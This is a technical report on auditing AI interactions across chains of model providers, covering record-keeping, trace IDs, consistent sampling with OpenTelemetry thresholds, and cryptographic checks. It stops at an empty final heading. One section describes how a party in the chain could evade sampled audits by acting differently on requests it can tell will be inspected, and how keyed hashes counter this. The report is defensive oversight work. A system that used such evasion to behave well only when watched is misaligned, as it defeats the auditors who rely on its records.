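# Auditing AI interactions across chains of model providers: consistent sampling and record-keeping

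## The chain of providers behind one AI interaction

An auditor of an AI interaction tries to establish afterwards what someone asked an AI system to do, what the system did, and which organisation was responsible for each step. An interaction here means one request to the system and all the work that goes into answering it, including calls to other models and to outside tools. In many products, several companies share this work. The company whose name is on the chat window often rents its language model (the program that generates the text) from a second company, which may run it on a third company's computers, while the tools the model can call belong to other companies. These organisations form a provider chain. Each has at most a record of its own part, so an auditor who wants a full account has to collect records of the same interaction from all of them and fit them together.

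### One refund, five organisations

In an invented example, a shopper tells an online shop's assistant that her £40 kettle arrived broken and that she wants her money back.

Her message goes first to the application, the software that the shop or its hired developer runs. The application adds a system prompt before her message, containing standing instructions such as the shop's refund policy. It also attaches her order details and a list of tools that the model may call, one of which issues refunds. It may remove information, such as a card number she typed by mistake. The customer's words, the model's answers and the payment result all pass through the application, which could store all of them. It has no visibility into what happens to its request further along the chain.

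The request then reaches a gateway, router or reseller, an intermediary that passes requests and responses between a customer and a model provider. According to OpenRouter's *Quickstart*, the company offers hundreds of models through one endpoint and handles fallbacks to other models automatically. Customers can keep settings at the gateway instead of in their own code. In OpenRouter's *Presets*, these settings include the system prompt, the choice of model and the routing rules, so the gateway may add instructions that appear nowhere in the shop's software. The gateway handles the full text in both directions but may keep none of it. OpenRouter stores prompts and responses only if the customer opts in or if it flags the content as possible child sexual abuse material. Customers who turn on logging can see the prompt, response, model, provider, token counts and cost, but no text from before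 they turned it on.

The model provider receives whatever the intermediary forwards. It cannot see the shopper directly and may not know which shop the request serves. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, in October 2026 the company gave gateways and resellers a way to declare which of their customers each request is for. The provider may filter or edit the input. The records it could keep include, in OpenAI's case, abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts and responses, and application state, which is data that some features need to work. The model requests a refund by returning a tool call, a piece of structured text that names the refund tool and fills in an order number and an amount. The gateway passes this back to the application, which decides whether to act on it.

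The cloud host sits beneath the model provider. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this party the compute provider and defines it as the one that supplies and maintains the hardware. It can meter how much computation ran and when. Whether it could also log the text depends on who operates the model service on its machines. This can vary even within one cloud. Anthropic lists two versions of its models on Google Cloud, one managed by Anthropic and the other by Google. An auditor would need to find out which version the gateway had bought to know whom to ask for any logs of the text.

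The payment tool comes last and receives an amount, an order reference and the shop's credentials. As Chan and colleagues point out, a tool provider knows only about the outputs relevant to its own service. The payment company therefore has the best evidence that money moved but almost none about why, and it may not even know that an AI system was involved. The refund takes at least two requests to the model, because once the application receives the payment company's confirmation, it adds it to the conversation and sends the whole conversation through the chain again so that the model can tell the shopper her refund is on its way.

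### Where the model's memory comes from

The second request has to carry the whole conversation because most model interfaces are stateless, meaning they keep nothing from one request to the next. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, developers must send the full history every time, and the earlier assistant turns in that history need not have come from the model. OpenAI likewise describes each text-generation request as independent and stateless. The client (the program making the request, here the shop's application) supplies the text that looks like memory. This can be true of longer-term memory too. Anthropic's memory tool lets the model read and write files across conversations, but the developer stores and controls those files.

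This report therefore distinguishes a record, which is what one organisation stores about its own part of an interaction, from a transcript, which is the sequence of messages, tool calls and results that someone presents as the interaction's history. A model provider that stores an incoming request in full has an accurate record of what it received, but most of what it received is a transcript that the client assembled. Suppose the transcript shows the assistant promising a refund yesterday. The provider's record of today's request proves only that the client sent that text. To find out whether the model wrote it, the provider would have to check its own record of yesterday's response, and anyone who forges a history relies on nobody doing so.

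There are exceptions. OpenAI stores a conversation on its servers if the developer asks. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, but a thread expires five minutes after its last request, so it can't serve as an archive. On some 2026 models and accounts, when the client sends back a block of the model's earlier reasoning, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* checks that the text before that block has not changed.

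### How the input changes on the way

Suppose the shopper's conversation is long. Early on, the application looked up her order and found that the shop had already refunded £15 for a late delivery. Midway through, she wrote that she would accept store credit. The application sends all of this, but the model may not receive either fact.

The model provider can remove the £15 from the prompt. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature, which the developer has to switch on, that clears the oldest tool results once the conversation passes a set length. The provider's servers replace each result with a placeholder before the model gets the prompt. By default, clearing starts at 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and spares the three most recent tool uses. A refund chat would be unlikely to get that long, but developers can set the threshold much lower. The application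 keeps the unedited history, so an investigator who read only that copy would see the £15 and conclude that the model had ignored it when it proposed paying back the full £40. The provider's response reports how many results and tokens were cleared, but an application that saves only the text of the answer loses this information.

The remark about store credit can disappear at the gateway. The compression option in OpenRouter's *Message Transforms* removes or truncates messages from the middle of a prompt until the prompt fits the model. It is on by default for endpoints that take 8,192 tokens or fewer, and customers must turn it on for others. Companies can run their own gateways with LiteLLM, which can add further components. In the set-up described in LiteLLM's *Prompt Compression (Headroom)*, the gateway calls a separate service that rewrites the messages, and neither the client nor the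 model provider contacts that service directly. In another set-up, described in LiteLLM's *Claude Code* guide, the gateway uses a second model to summarise the history and inserts the summary at the front.

Sometimes the application's own copy of the message history gets shorter too. One of Anthropic's developer tools has the model write a summary, then replaces the entire history with it. In Anthropic's example, this cuts nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. The application loses the original unless it saved a copy elsewhere.

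Retries and caches affect how many requests each party counts. If a model host times out just after the model has produced the refund call, the gateway may try another host, and the first host keeps a record of a refund call that never reached the shop. If the gateway answers a repeated question from a cache of stored responses, the application records an answer for which the model provider has no request. Prompt caching doesn't create this gap, because the request still reaches the provider, which only reuses its earlier processing of an identical opening passage, and the model works from the same text.

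All of this is ordinary engineering, so a mismatch between the application's record and the model provider's is weak evidence of tampering. However, what one party sent should match what the next party received. If every party logged both what it received and what it passed on, an auditor could check each link in the chain. A difference across a link would point to a fault in transit or a false record, while an organisation would have to explain any difference between its own two logs.

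### Joining and checking the records

To find matching records, the auditor needs an identifier that they share. The parties can pass a trace ID along the chain with the request, so that each can file its record under the same ID. The record of one step is called a span. In October 2026, Anthropic began exporting spans for requests to its models, in beta, using OpenTelemetry, a widely used open format for such data. If one party drops the trace ID, the auditor has to go back to matching records by times and amounts.

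Checking uses tools from cryptography, including hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one character of the data gives a different hash, and nobody can feasibly construct two texts with the same hash. The shop and the gateway could compare hashes of a request without showing each other the text, provided that both had stored it in exactly the same form. A digital signature is a value that a signer computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message. If the model provider signed its responses, a forged promise of a refund would fail this verification.

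A commitment is a published hash that fixes the content of a record without revealing it. If the payment company publishes one today and shows the record to an auditor next year, the auditor can verify that nobody has altered it in between. For a record as short as "refund, £40", the company would have to add a random value before hashing, because otherwise an outsider could hash every plausible amount and see which one matched. None of these tools ensures that a record is true, because a company can also sign and commit to a false entry.

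### Why several parties should keep logs

The proposal to have several parties keep logs goes back to Chan and colleagues, who were writing about AI agents, systems that pursue complex goals with limited supervision. They discussed activity logs alongside real-time monitoring and identifiers that mark an agent's requests. They wanted logs from both sides of a tool call because each side can provide different information. The deployer, which operates the system and serves it to users, can show how a tool affected the system's overall behaviour, while the tool provider can show more about the tool's own effects. In the refund case, the application's log might contain the assistant's reason for issuing a refund, while the payment company's might contain two refunds for the same order.

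They analysed the idea but did not build or test it, and they explicitly do not urge immediate adoption. Their main worry is privacy. If agents act for people across much of life, information about the agents is close to information about the people. They would therefore keep more detailed logs only where the risk is higher, and limit access to the minimum an investigation needs. They also allow for logs that hold only summaries or samples of what an agent did.

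Their central case is simpler than the refund chain in one respect, because its deployer can see all of an agent's inputs and outputs by default. In the refund chain, no party can see everything, since the application never gets the edited prompt and the model provider can't see the payment directly. This strengthens the argument for having several parties keep logs, and it adds the gateway to the parties that ought to keep one.

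Neumann and Singh reach a similar conclusion from auditing practice in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026). They argue that auditors mostly test a model in isolation or treat a finished application as a black box. The first method leaves out the prompts, filters and databases around the model, and the second may show that something went wrong but not where. In their example, an employee tells a workplace mental-health chatbot that he feels overwhelmed. A database adds his recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside classifier labels this a crisis, and a passing complaint becomes a formal report, possibly without any component malfunctioning. Similarly, in the overpaid kettle example, the model reliably subtracts the £15 when it is told about it, and the editing feature works as documented.

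Their evidence is a survey of the auditing literature plus constructed examples, so it does not show how often such failures happen. Borrowing a metaphor from earlier work, they also compare an AI supply chain to a blended soup, in which a taster can no longer pick out the ingredient that spoiled it. For record-keepers, this means that matching records would show where the text changed, but not always which change produced the outcome. To learn that, someone might have to rerun the interaction with one change undone.

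An auditor who writes to all five organisations about the refund has three things to find out. The first is whether they all kept the same interactions. Storing everything is expensive and intrusive, so some will keep only a sample, and if each draws its own at random, few interactions will be in every sample. The second is whether the records can be compared, since one organisation may have stored the full text, another a token count and a third only an amount of money. The third is whether to believe the records, since each comes from an organisation that may turn out to be at fault.

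## The mathematics of sampling the same interactions at every provider

Suppose three companies in the refund chain each keep a random sample of the interactions they handle. The application keeps 10%, the gateway 1% and the model provider 5%. If each company samples independently, the chance that all three keep a given interaction is the product of their rates, 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 0.005%. From a million interactions, an auditor would get about 50 complete-chain records, each a set of matching records from every provider in the chain (here, these three).

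Consistent sampling gives the auditor many more complete-chain records without requiring the companies to store more. Whenever one party keeps an interaction, every party with an equal or higher sampling rate keeps it too. The gateway's 1% therefore lies entirely inside the model provider's 5%, which lies inside the application's 10%. The auditor gets 10,000 complete-chain records from the same million interactions.

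| Out of a million interactions | Independent draws | Consistent sampling |
|---|---|---|
| All three companies keep a record | 50 | 10,000 |
| Exactly two do | 6,350 | 40,000 |
| Exactly one does | 147,150 | 50,000 |
| None does | 846,450 | 900,000 |

Either way, the companies store 160,000 records between them. Independent draws spread these over about 15.4% of interactions (1 − 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.95), while consistent sampling concentrates them on 10%. Consistent sampling is therefore better for privacy, because fewer customers have their conversations stored anywhere, but it makes an auditor less likely to find a rare fault that any single record would reveal. An auditor who has to compare the companies' records needs the overlap, and the advantage of consistent sampling grows with the length of the chain. If five companies each sampled at 10%, all five would have records of the same 10 interactions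 in a million with independent draws, and 100,000 with consistent sampling.

### From network packets to AI requests

*Trajectory Sampling for Direct Traffic Observation* (Duffield and Grossglauser, 2001) addresses this problem for internet traffic, which travels in packets, small blocks of data that routers pass from one link to the next. The goal was to see which paths packets took through a network while collecting data on only a few packets. If each link picked packets at random, nobody could reconstruct a path. The paper proposes that every link apply the same hash function to a packet's content and keep the packet if the result falls within a fixed range. Every link computes the same result from the same packet, so either all the links on its path report it or none do, and they don't need to communicate.

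The hash must leave out any part of the packet that routers change, such as a counter that each router reduces by one. It must also behave like a random draw even though it follows a fixed rule. Duffield and Grossglauser checked this on million-packet recordings of real traffic, most of it between a campus network and the outside world. When the hash covered the first 40 bytes of each packet, statistical tests could not distinguish the addresses in the sample from those in the full recording. When it covered only the 20-byte header, too many packets looked identical and the sample stopped resembling a random one. Duffield and Grossglauser left a trial across a whole network to future work.

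Hashing the content would work badly for AI interactions. Little of the content stays the same between the application and the payment company, so the parties would get unrelated results if each hashed what it received. Many messages are also identical. If thousands of shoppers open with "hello", sampling by a hash of the opening message would keep all of their conversations or none of them.

The alternative is to attach a random number R, between 0 and 1, to the request at the start and pass it along. *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (Ertl, 2021) describes this method for distributed software, where many services cooperate on one request. Each party keeps its record if R is below its own sampling rate. If R is 0.007, the gateway, the model provider and the application all keep their records. If R is 0.03, the gateway discards its record and the other two keep theirs.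 If R is 0.08, only the application keeps its record. The chance that every party keeps its record therefore equals the lowest sampling rate in the chain. The party that starts the trace can generate R independently of the trace ID, or every party can compute R from the trace ID, which they have to pass along anyway.

### One decision in hexadecimal

OpenTelemetry, whose format Anthropic uses for its spans, has turned this idea into a specification. In OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, R is a whole number of 56 bits, so it has 2^56 possible values (about 72 quadrillion). Each party converts its sampling probability p into a rejection threshold:

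T = (1 − p) × 2^56

A party keeps its record if R ≥ T and discards it otherwise. This reverses Ertl's rule by keeping records with high values of R instead of low ones, but the samples nest in the same way. T is the number of possible values of R for which the party discards its record, so a party that keeps everything has a threshold of 0.

Software writes these 56-bit numbers as fourteen hexadecimal digits, each 0 to 9 or a to f. For the gateway's 1%, T is 0.99 × 2^56, which after rounding is fd70a400000000. OpenTelemetry drops the trailing zeros and writes fd70a4. The application's threshold at 10% is e666, and the model provider's at 5% is f333.

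Suppose a request arrives with R = fe123456789abc, a value from a worked example in Elastic's *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry*. The gateway compares R with its threshold, T = fd70a400000000, digit by digit from the left. Both begin with f, but the second digit is e in R and d in T, so R is larger and the gateway keeps its record. In decimal, R is 71,514,660,082,850,492 and T is 71,337,018,784,743,424. The other two companies have lower thresholds, so they must keep their records too.

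| Value of R | Application (10%, T = e666) | Model provider (5%, T = f333) | Gateway (1%, T = fd70a4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| fe123456789abc | keep | keep | keep |
| f9c41b7a30d25e | keep | keep | discard |
| 48eb211c80319c | discard | discard | discard |

Rounding the threshold changes the sampling rate slightly. With four significant digits, OpenTelemetry's recommended default, a 1% sampler keeps about 1.00002% of interactions. This does no harm as long as the party reports the rounded threshold, because anyone can then calculate the actual rate.

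### How the number reaches every party

A web request carries headers, lines of metadata that come before its content. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines two headers for tracing. The first, traceparent, looks like this:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

It consists of a version number, a trace ID of 32 hexadecimal digits, the caller's span ID, and two digits of flags. Each party that records a span puts its own span ID in the third field and passes on the trace ID unchanged. Under OpenTelemetry's scheme, the last 14 digits of the trace ID normally serve as R. In this example they are 48eb211c80319c, the value in the bottom row of the table above.

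The other header, tracestate, can hold entries from up to 32 tracing systems. OpenTelemetry's entry might be `ot=th:fd70a4;rv:fe123456789abc`. The "th" value is the sampling threshold, which a sampler writes only when it decides to keep a record. To decode it, a reader adds zeros to the end until it has 14 digits. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* gives the example of "th:c", which stands for c followed by thirteen zeros. That is three quarters of 2^56, so the sampling probability is 25%. The "rv" value is an explicit R, used when the trace ID isn't random or when several traces should share the same R. If present, it overrides the digits of the trace ID.

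The "sampled" flag in traceparent indicates that the caller may have recorded the request. In W3C's example, an outside software service knows nothing about its caller's tracing system but can use the flag to record the requests that its caller also recorded. W3C treats the flag as a recommendation because the caller may have a bug or abuse the flag, and because the recipient may be too busy to record as much as the caller does. If every other company followed the flag, the application would control what they keep. With a shared R, each company can set its own rate and the samples still overlap.

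OpenTelemetry's earlier sampler, which selects traces by a ratio, was supposed to achieve this too. Its rules require a deterministic hash of the trace ID, and a sampler with a higher rate must keep every trace that one with a lower rate would keep. But OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* acknowledges that nobody specified the exact algorithm, so libraries for different programming languages, or even two versions of the same library, may make different sampling decisions about the same trace ID. If the gateway's library used the first half of the ID and the model provider's used the second half, the two would in effect be sampling independently, even though each was consistent with itself. OpenTelemetry therefore recommended this sampler only for the first span of a trace, with later spans following that first decision.

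OpenTelemetry later explained that the working group had got stuck on which bits of a trace ID everyone could trust to be random. W3C answered this in a second version of its standard, Trace Context Level 2, which adds a flag. The party that creates a trace ID sets this flag to declare that the rightmost seven bytes (56 bits) are random.

### Why a later stage cannot raise the rate

Each company in the chain may choose any sampling rate, including one higher than that of the company before it. For example, the model provider can keep 5% of interactions even if the gateway in front of it keeps 1%. The restriction applies to what a company does with its records after making them.

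Suppose the application keeps 10% of interactions for a month and then moves a tenth of those records into a permanent archive. It should select them by applying the 1% threshold to the same R, so that the archive holds exactly the interactions that the gateway keeps at 1%. A fresh random draw would also leave 1% of interactions in the archive, but about nine in ten of the gateway's records would have no match there.

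The application can't go back to 10% because it has deleted the other records. It also can't relabel the archive as a 10% sample. Each record in a 1% sample represents 100 interactions but would be counted as 10, making every total ten times too low. OpenTelemetry therefore lets later stages raise the threshold but never lower it.

### Estimating totals from the records

Each record stands for 1/p interactions, which is called its adjusted count. An auditor can calculate it from the threshold T as 2^56 / (2^56 − T). If the model provider's 5% sample contains 300 requests that include a refund tool, the provider handled about 6,000 such requests, because each one counts for 20.

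To estimate totals from complete-chain records, the auditor has to scale up by the lowest sampling rate in the chain, here 1%. Suppose that in 12,000 of the million interactions, the text that reached the model provider differed from what the application had sent. About 120 of the 10,000 complete-chain records would show the difference. Multiplying by 100 gives an estimate of about 12,000, with a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of about 1,090. With independent draws, the 50 complete-chain records would contain 0.6 such cases on average. More often than not the auditor would find none, and finding just one would give an estimate of 20,000.

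The auditor doesn't need the gateway's record, though, to establish that the text changed between the application and the model provider. The records of the application and the model provider are enough, and under consistent sampling they overlap in 5% of interactions. That yields about 600 cases, each representing 20 interactions, and the standard error falls to about 480. Ertl proved the general rule that the right weight depends on the lowest sampling rate among the records needed to answer the question. The auditor needs the gateway's record only to determine on which side of the gateway the change happened.

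Auditors can make two mistakes with incomplete sets of records. The first is to give every record in a set the weight of the rarest one. For example, an auditor might want to know how many records the application and the gateway would have stored in total without sampling. The correct total is two per interaction.

- In 90% of interactions neither company keeps anything, and these contribute zero.
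- In 9%, only the application's record exists. With a rate of 10% it counts for 10, which contributes 0.09 × 10 = 0.9.
- In 1%, both records exist. If each counted for 100, this would contribute 0.01 × 200 = 2, and the average would be 2.9 instead of 2.

The auditor can correct this by giving each record the weight set by its own company's rate. A pair then counts for 100 + 10 = 110, and the average is 0.9 + 1.1 = 2, the correct value. In Ertl's version of this example, the more complete sets of records have to compensate for the errors that the less complete ones introduce. His general method does this for any quantity, and the auditor does not need to know which sets are complete.

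The other mistake is to read a missing record as a missing event. Suppose the auditor looks for refunds that the application approved and the payment company never paid. If the application keeps 10% of its records and the payment company 1%, then nine out of ten of the application's records have no matching payment record, even if every refund was paid. Ertl's method would still give the right answer on average, but only by giving each matched pair of records a weight of −90, and his proof that the method reduces the error doesn't cover such questions.

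If the auditor knows the payment company's threshold, a simpler method is to check only interactions for which R meets it, because the payment company should have a record of each one. A missing record is worth investigating, though the explanation may be innocent, such as a report lost on its way to the collector. *Trajectory Sampling with Unreliable Reporting* (Duffield and Grossglauser, 2004) extends trajectory sampling to handle such losses. The auditor has to get the threshold from the payment company, preferably in advance, because she can't recover the sampling rate from records that were discarded.

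All of these estimates require every party to sample at a rate above zero and to set that rate independently of R. A party with a rate of zero keeps no records from which to extrapolate.

### Calls, sessions and accounts

All interactions under one trace ID share the same R, so they are kept or discarded together. The auditor wants this when an AI agent makes 20 model calls to complete one task, because if each call had its own R, a company that samples at 1% would almost never keep all 20. But the sample contains less information than its size suggests, because calls in the same trace resemble each other. They come from the same customer, use the same tools and may all be affected by the same early mistake.

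Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of calls per trace. The correlation ρ is 0 if calls in the same trace are no more alike than calls from different traces, and 1 if they are identical in what the auditor is measuring. For 20 calls per trace and a ρ of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. A sample of 10,000 calls from 500 agent runs is then only as precise as a sample of about 950 independent calls, and its margin of error is more than three times as wide as it would be if all 10,000 were independent. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the sample is equivalent to about 3,450 independent calls. With a ρ of 1, it is equivalent to 500, one for each run.

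The value of ρ depends on the question. If the auditor wants to know how often a gateway substitutes a different model, the gateway may well do so for every call in a run or for none, and ρ would be close to 1. A time-out may affect only one call in a run, which would make ρ lower. The auditor therefore has to estimate ρ from the records for each question, or avoid the issue by counting interactions instead of calls.

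Some audits may work better if companies sample whole conversations instead of single traces. To check whether the assistant promised the shopper a refund the day before, the auditor needs the provider's records from both days, and these normally have different trace IDs. At a sampling rate of 1%, a company would keep both days' records in only one case out of 10,000. OpenTelemetry allows several traces to share one "rv" value, so the application could give all requests in a conversation the same R. The company would then keep both records in one case out of 100. The application has to do this, because a model provider that receives independent requests can't tell which ones belong together.

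The companies could sample whole accounts by the same method, which would suit an investigation of misuse spread over many small requests. However, for accounts with 200 interactions and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so the auditor would learn little about ordinary traffic from a given number of records. The burden on privacy would also be uneven, because the companies would store every interaction from a few customers and none from the others. Unless the application changes each account's R from time to time, the same customers would stay in the sample indefinitely.

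### When a party drops or restarts the trace

Consistent sampling fails if R doesn't reach every provider. W3C requires tracing tools that receive a traceparent header to send one on, and it expects services that don't do tracing to forward the header unchanged. But a recipient that can't parse the header's version number is supposed to restart the trace with a new trace ID. A company might also restart traces where requests enter its network, so that outsiders can't choose its identifiers.

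If the gateway restarts the trace when a request arrives, the application samples by one R while the gateway and the model provider use another. The chance of a complete-chain record falls from 1% to 10% × 1% = 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million. If the gateway instead reads the header but fails to forward it, the model provider must start a new trace, and the chance is 1% × 5% = 0.05%, or 500 in a million. If both links break, the chance falls back to 50 in a million.

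A gateway that needs to restart traces could avoid most of the damage by logging the old ID next to the new one, so that the auditor can join the surviving records, and by copying the old R into the "rv" field of the new trace. OpenTelemetry designed this field partly to carry over sampling decisions from other systems.

Smaller losses can also do harm. A party shortening a long tracestate header should remove very long entries first, then work from the end of the list, where the least recently updated entries are. Losing the OpenTelemetry entry this way does not affect the selection if R comes from the trace ID, but if R was in the entry's "rv" field, the next party takes R from the trace ID instead, so its R differs from the one used by everyone before it. The flag that marks a trace ID as random is lost whenever a request passes through a system that supports only the first version of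 the W3C standard. OpenTelemetry's new sampler then treats the ID as random and logs a warning. If the last digits are actually a counter or a timestamp, the company may keep far more or far less than its nominal rate.

Even with an intact trace ID, the auditor can't tell whether a set of records is complete, because caches and retries change how many records each party has. Ertl notes that to recognise a complete trace, the parties would have to collect extra information, such as how many further calls each of them made.

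### Rules and late decisions

A 1% sample misses 99 out of 100 cases, including the serious ones. Companies may therefore want to keep a larger share of some kinds of interactions than of others. OpenTelemetry gives the example of a shop's software that always keeps checkouts, never keeps the automatic checks that a server is running, and keeps 10% of everything else. The application in the refund case could keep every interaction in which the model requests a refund.

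Such rules are compatible with consistent sampling as long as they don't depend on R or anything derived from it. A rule may use any other feature of the interaction to set the threshold, which is then compared with R to determine whether the interaction is sampled. For refunds, the application's threshold would be 0 and the adjusted count 1. For everything else, the threshold would be e666 and the adjusted count 10.

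A provider can easily break this condition by accident. Suppose the model provider keeps only the requests that arrive with the "sampled" flag and gives each an adjusted count of 1, because it keeps 100% of flagged requests. The application set the flag because R met the application's threshold, so the provider's rule also depends on R. The flagged requests are a 10% sample, so the provider's totals would be ten times too low. To correct them, the provider would have to use the application's threshold from the "th" field. If that field is missing, OpenTelemetry requires samplers that follow the flag to leave the probability unstated, since nobody could verify a guess.

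The application and the payment company know when they are handling a refund, but the gateway would have to inspect the model's tool calls to find out. If it doesn't, it keeps records of refunds at the same 1% rate as everything else. The auditor then gets complete-chain records for only 1% of refunds, however many the other companies keep.

Head sampling decides at the start whether to keep a trace, whereas tail sampling waits until the whole trace is available. Tail sampling can therefore take account of features that only emerge at the end, such as the shop refunding the same order twice. As Ertl explains, the system first has to collect every span, send all the spans of a trace to the same place and hold them there until the trace is finished. A single company needs only enough computing resources to do this. In a provider chain, one organisation would have to receive everyone's records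 of every interaction. Alternatively, each company could hold its own records until a coordinator announced which trace IDs to keep, but then they would all have to store everything temporarily, which sampling was meant to avoid.

Tail sampling can use the same thresholds. The coordinator might set the rate at 100% for double refunds and 1% for the rest, and the adjusted counts would remain valid. Tail sampling can't help with complaints that arrive a week later, when the companies have discarded most of their records. Sampling of any kind is therefore much better for estimating how often something goes wrong than for explaining what happened to a particular customer.

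### The state of the specifications

The first version of W3C's standard, which covers the trace ID and both headers, has been a finished recommendation since 2020. The second version, which adds the flag for random trace IDs, is still a draft. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) listed it as a Candidate Recommendation, with completion expected in the last quarter of 2025, but OpenTelemetry still called it one in August 2026.

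OpenTelemetry's sampling specification isn't final either. The core text had the status "Development" in April 2026, and the new probability sampler had the same status in August. The old ratio sampler, whose algorithm is unspecified, is deprecated but officially stable. OpenTelemetry has told developers not to change that sampler's behaviour until at least January 1, 2027, so two companies that use OpenTelemetry may still sample inconsistently.

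Elastic, which sells monitoring software, reports that it has added the new scheme to OpenTelemetry's libraries for Java, JavaScript and Python, though the Python example relies on a module that is still experimental. Elastic did this so that companies could estimate their total traffic from a sample. Elastic explains how users can check the estimates against a known load but gives no results from such a test.

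These methods were designed for services that cooperate. In OpenTelemetry's example of consistent sampling, one operator runs a frontend that keeps 100% of traces, a storage service that keeps 10% and a cache that keeps 0.1%. The operator sets all three rates and has no reason to cheat. Neither OpenTelemetry's specification nor Elastic's account gives an example of different AI companies sampling by a shared R. Anthropic's export of spans is a step towards joining records, but a company can export spans without using a shared R to select them. Between companies, the scheme would also need protection against providers that steer the selection, since whoever starts a trace generates R and could pick a value that makes everyone else discard their records.

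## Sampling when a provider has reason to avoid the audit

A company can cheat at consistent sampling even without steering the selection number R. R is visible in the request, so any company that knows the sampling rates can tell, when the request arrives, whether an auditor is likely to see it.

Suppose the gateway replaces the model the shop pays for with a cheaper one in 20% of requests, but never in a request it knows the auditor will sample. The auditor checks 10,000 records and finds no replacements. A larger sample drawn by the same visible rule would also contain none.

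Steering R is easier to notice, at least on a large scale. Without steering, about 10,000 requests in a million meet the threshold for a 1% sample, give or take 100. A gateway that counts only 5,000 has reason to suspect steering. But if the application steers just 50 sensitive conversations out of the sample, the expected count falls by half a record, too little to notice.

### The same problem in network measurement

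Network engineers encountered both weaknesses long before AI companies did. *Security Vulnerabilities and Solutions for Packet Sampling* (Goldberg and Rexford, 2007) gives two examples of senders with a reason to manipulate the sampling of internet traffic: a network of hijacked computers flooding a target, and a customer trying to avoid being billed.

Goldberg also contributed to the security considerations of RFC 5475, an internet standard that Zseby and colleagues published in 2009. For hash-based selection, the method behind trajectory sampling, the RFC assumes that attackers know the hash function, so a sender can work out in advance which packets the routers will select. Keeping the selected range of hash values secret helps only partly, because the sender can still produce a large set of packets that the routers will all select or all miss. Senders may also learn the outcome of past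 selections, for instance from a bill based on the sample. An AI provider would learn the outcome for a particular interaction whenever an auditor asked about it. Because the same packet always gets the same result, a sender can also reuse packets that the routers are known to have missed.

The standard's remedy is to add a secret parameter to the hash and change it repeatedly. All measuring points have to change it at about the same moment, or they stop selecting the same packets.

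RFC 5475 mainly addresses dishonest senders and assumes the measuring points are honest. In an AI provider chain, the companies being audited also keep the records. *Path-Quality Monitoring in the Presence of Adversaries* (Goldberg, Xiao et al., 2008) comes closer to this situation because it allows for any network between sender and receiver to drop, alter or delay packets. It points out that trajectory sampling fails if such a network can tell which packets are measured.

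*Retroactive Packet Sampling for Traffic Receipts* (Nikolopoulos, Pappas and colleagues, 2019) studies the closest match to this problem. Several networks each issue receipts for a sample of the packets they handle, and a monitor compares the receipts to find out which network lost or delayed traffic. A network judged on a small sample has a strong incentive to send those packets by its best route, which would make the resulting estimate wrong even though all the receipts were genuine.

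### Why a hash of the content does not help

Computing R from the text of a request would prevent whoever starts the trace from choosing R. But the text changes along the chain, and a single added space or a system prompt inserted by the gateway would make two companies' selections unrelated.

Canonicalisation means agreeing on one exact form for a piece of data and converting to it before hashing. For example, two companies might store the same refund call as:

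`{"order": 1187, "amount": 40.00}`

`{"amount":40,"order":1187}`

These mean the same thing but have different hashes. If both companies sort the fields alphabetically, remove the spaces between them and write numbers in their shortest form, both get the second version and the hashes match.

This removes only the differences that the companies foresaw and agreed to ignore. If the gateway has compressed the conversation, no formatting rule will make the two texts match. The companies could hash only a part that should stay the same, such as the shopper's latest message, but the application may have deleted a card number from that message, and the payment company never receives it.

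Canonicalisation can also hide changes that matter. A rule that reduces every run of spaces to one would conceal altered indentation in a Python program, where indentation determines what the code does. And if two companies implement different versions of the rules, the resulting hash mismatch looks just like tampering. Canonicalised hashes are therefore useful for comparing two records of the same message once the auditor has them, but selection should use the trace ID.

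### A key that only the auditor holds

A keyed hash depends on both the data and a secret key. Without the key, nobody can predict the result, even for data they chose. If the auditor computes R as a keyed hash of the trace ID, the application can still choose the trace ID but can't tell which choices lead to selection.

Goldberg and colleagues use this method between a sender and a receiver who share a key that the networks between them don't have. They prove that any secure protocol for their problem needs secret keys. In a provider chain it matters who gets the key, because a company that has it can compute R as each request arrives, and the selection is visible again. The auditor therefore has to keep the key to herself until the interactions are over. A daily cycle could work like this:

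1. The auditor picks a key and publishes a commitment to it, so that she can't switch keys later to obtain records she wants.
2. Every provider stores a record of every interaction under its trace ID.
3. At the end of the day the auditor reveals the key. Each provider computes R for every trace ID and applies the threshold rule.
4. The providers hand over the selected records and delete the rest.

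The same key and trace ID give the same R everywhere, so the sampled records cover the whole chain as long as every provider passes the trace ID on unchanged. The providers must store everything until the key is revealed, and all of them must trust the auditor. If she leaks the key to one provider, that provider can behave well only in the interactions that will be sampled, and the records won't reveal this.

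The computing time for a cryptographically strong hash is unlikely to be an obstacle for a company that spends seconds generating an answer. RFC 5475 encourages strong hash functions but makes a weaker one mandatory, because the strong ones took seven to ten times as long and routers have to process packets at full line speed.

The auditor has to time the reveal carefully. In the scheme of Nikolopoulos and colleagues, networks also learn only afterwards which packets were sampled. They show that in an earlier version of this idea, a network could hold packets back briefly, learn which ones would be sampled and treat those better. In their experiments, such a network could claim up to 41% less loss and delay than it caused. They changed the timing so that a network would have to hold packets for too long to gain anything. A daily reveal comes late enough for a chat that ends in minutes, but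 an AI agent that works on a task for three days would still be running when its provider learned that the auditor had selected it.

Revealing the key late stops providers from treating the sampled interactions better, but not from editing the records. Once the key is revealed, a provider knows which records the auditor will read and can correct them before handing them over.

### Committing first and drawing afterwards

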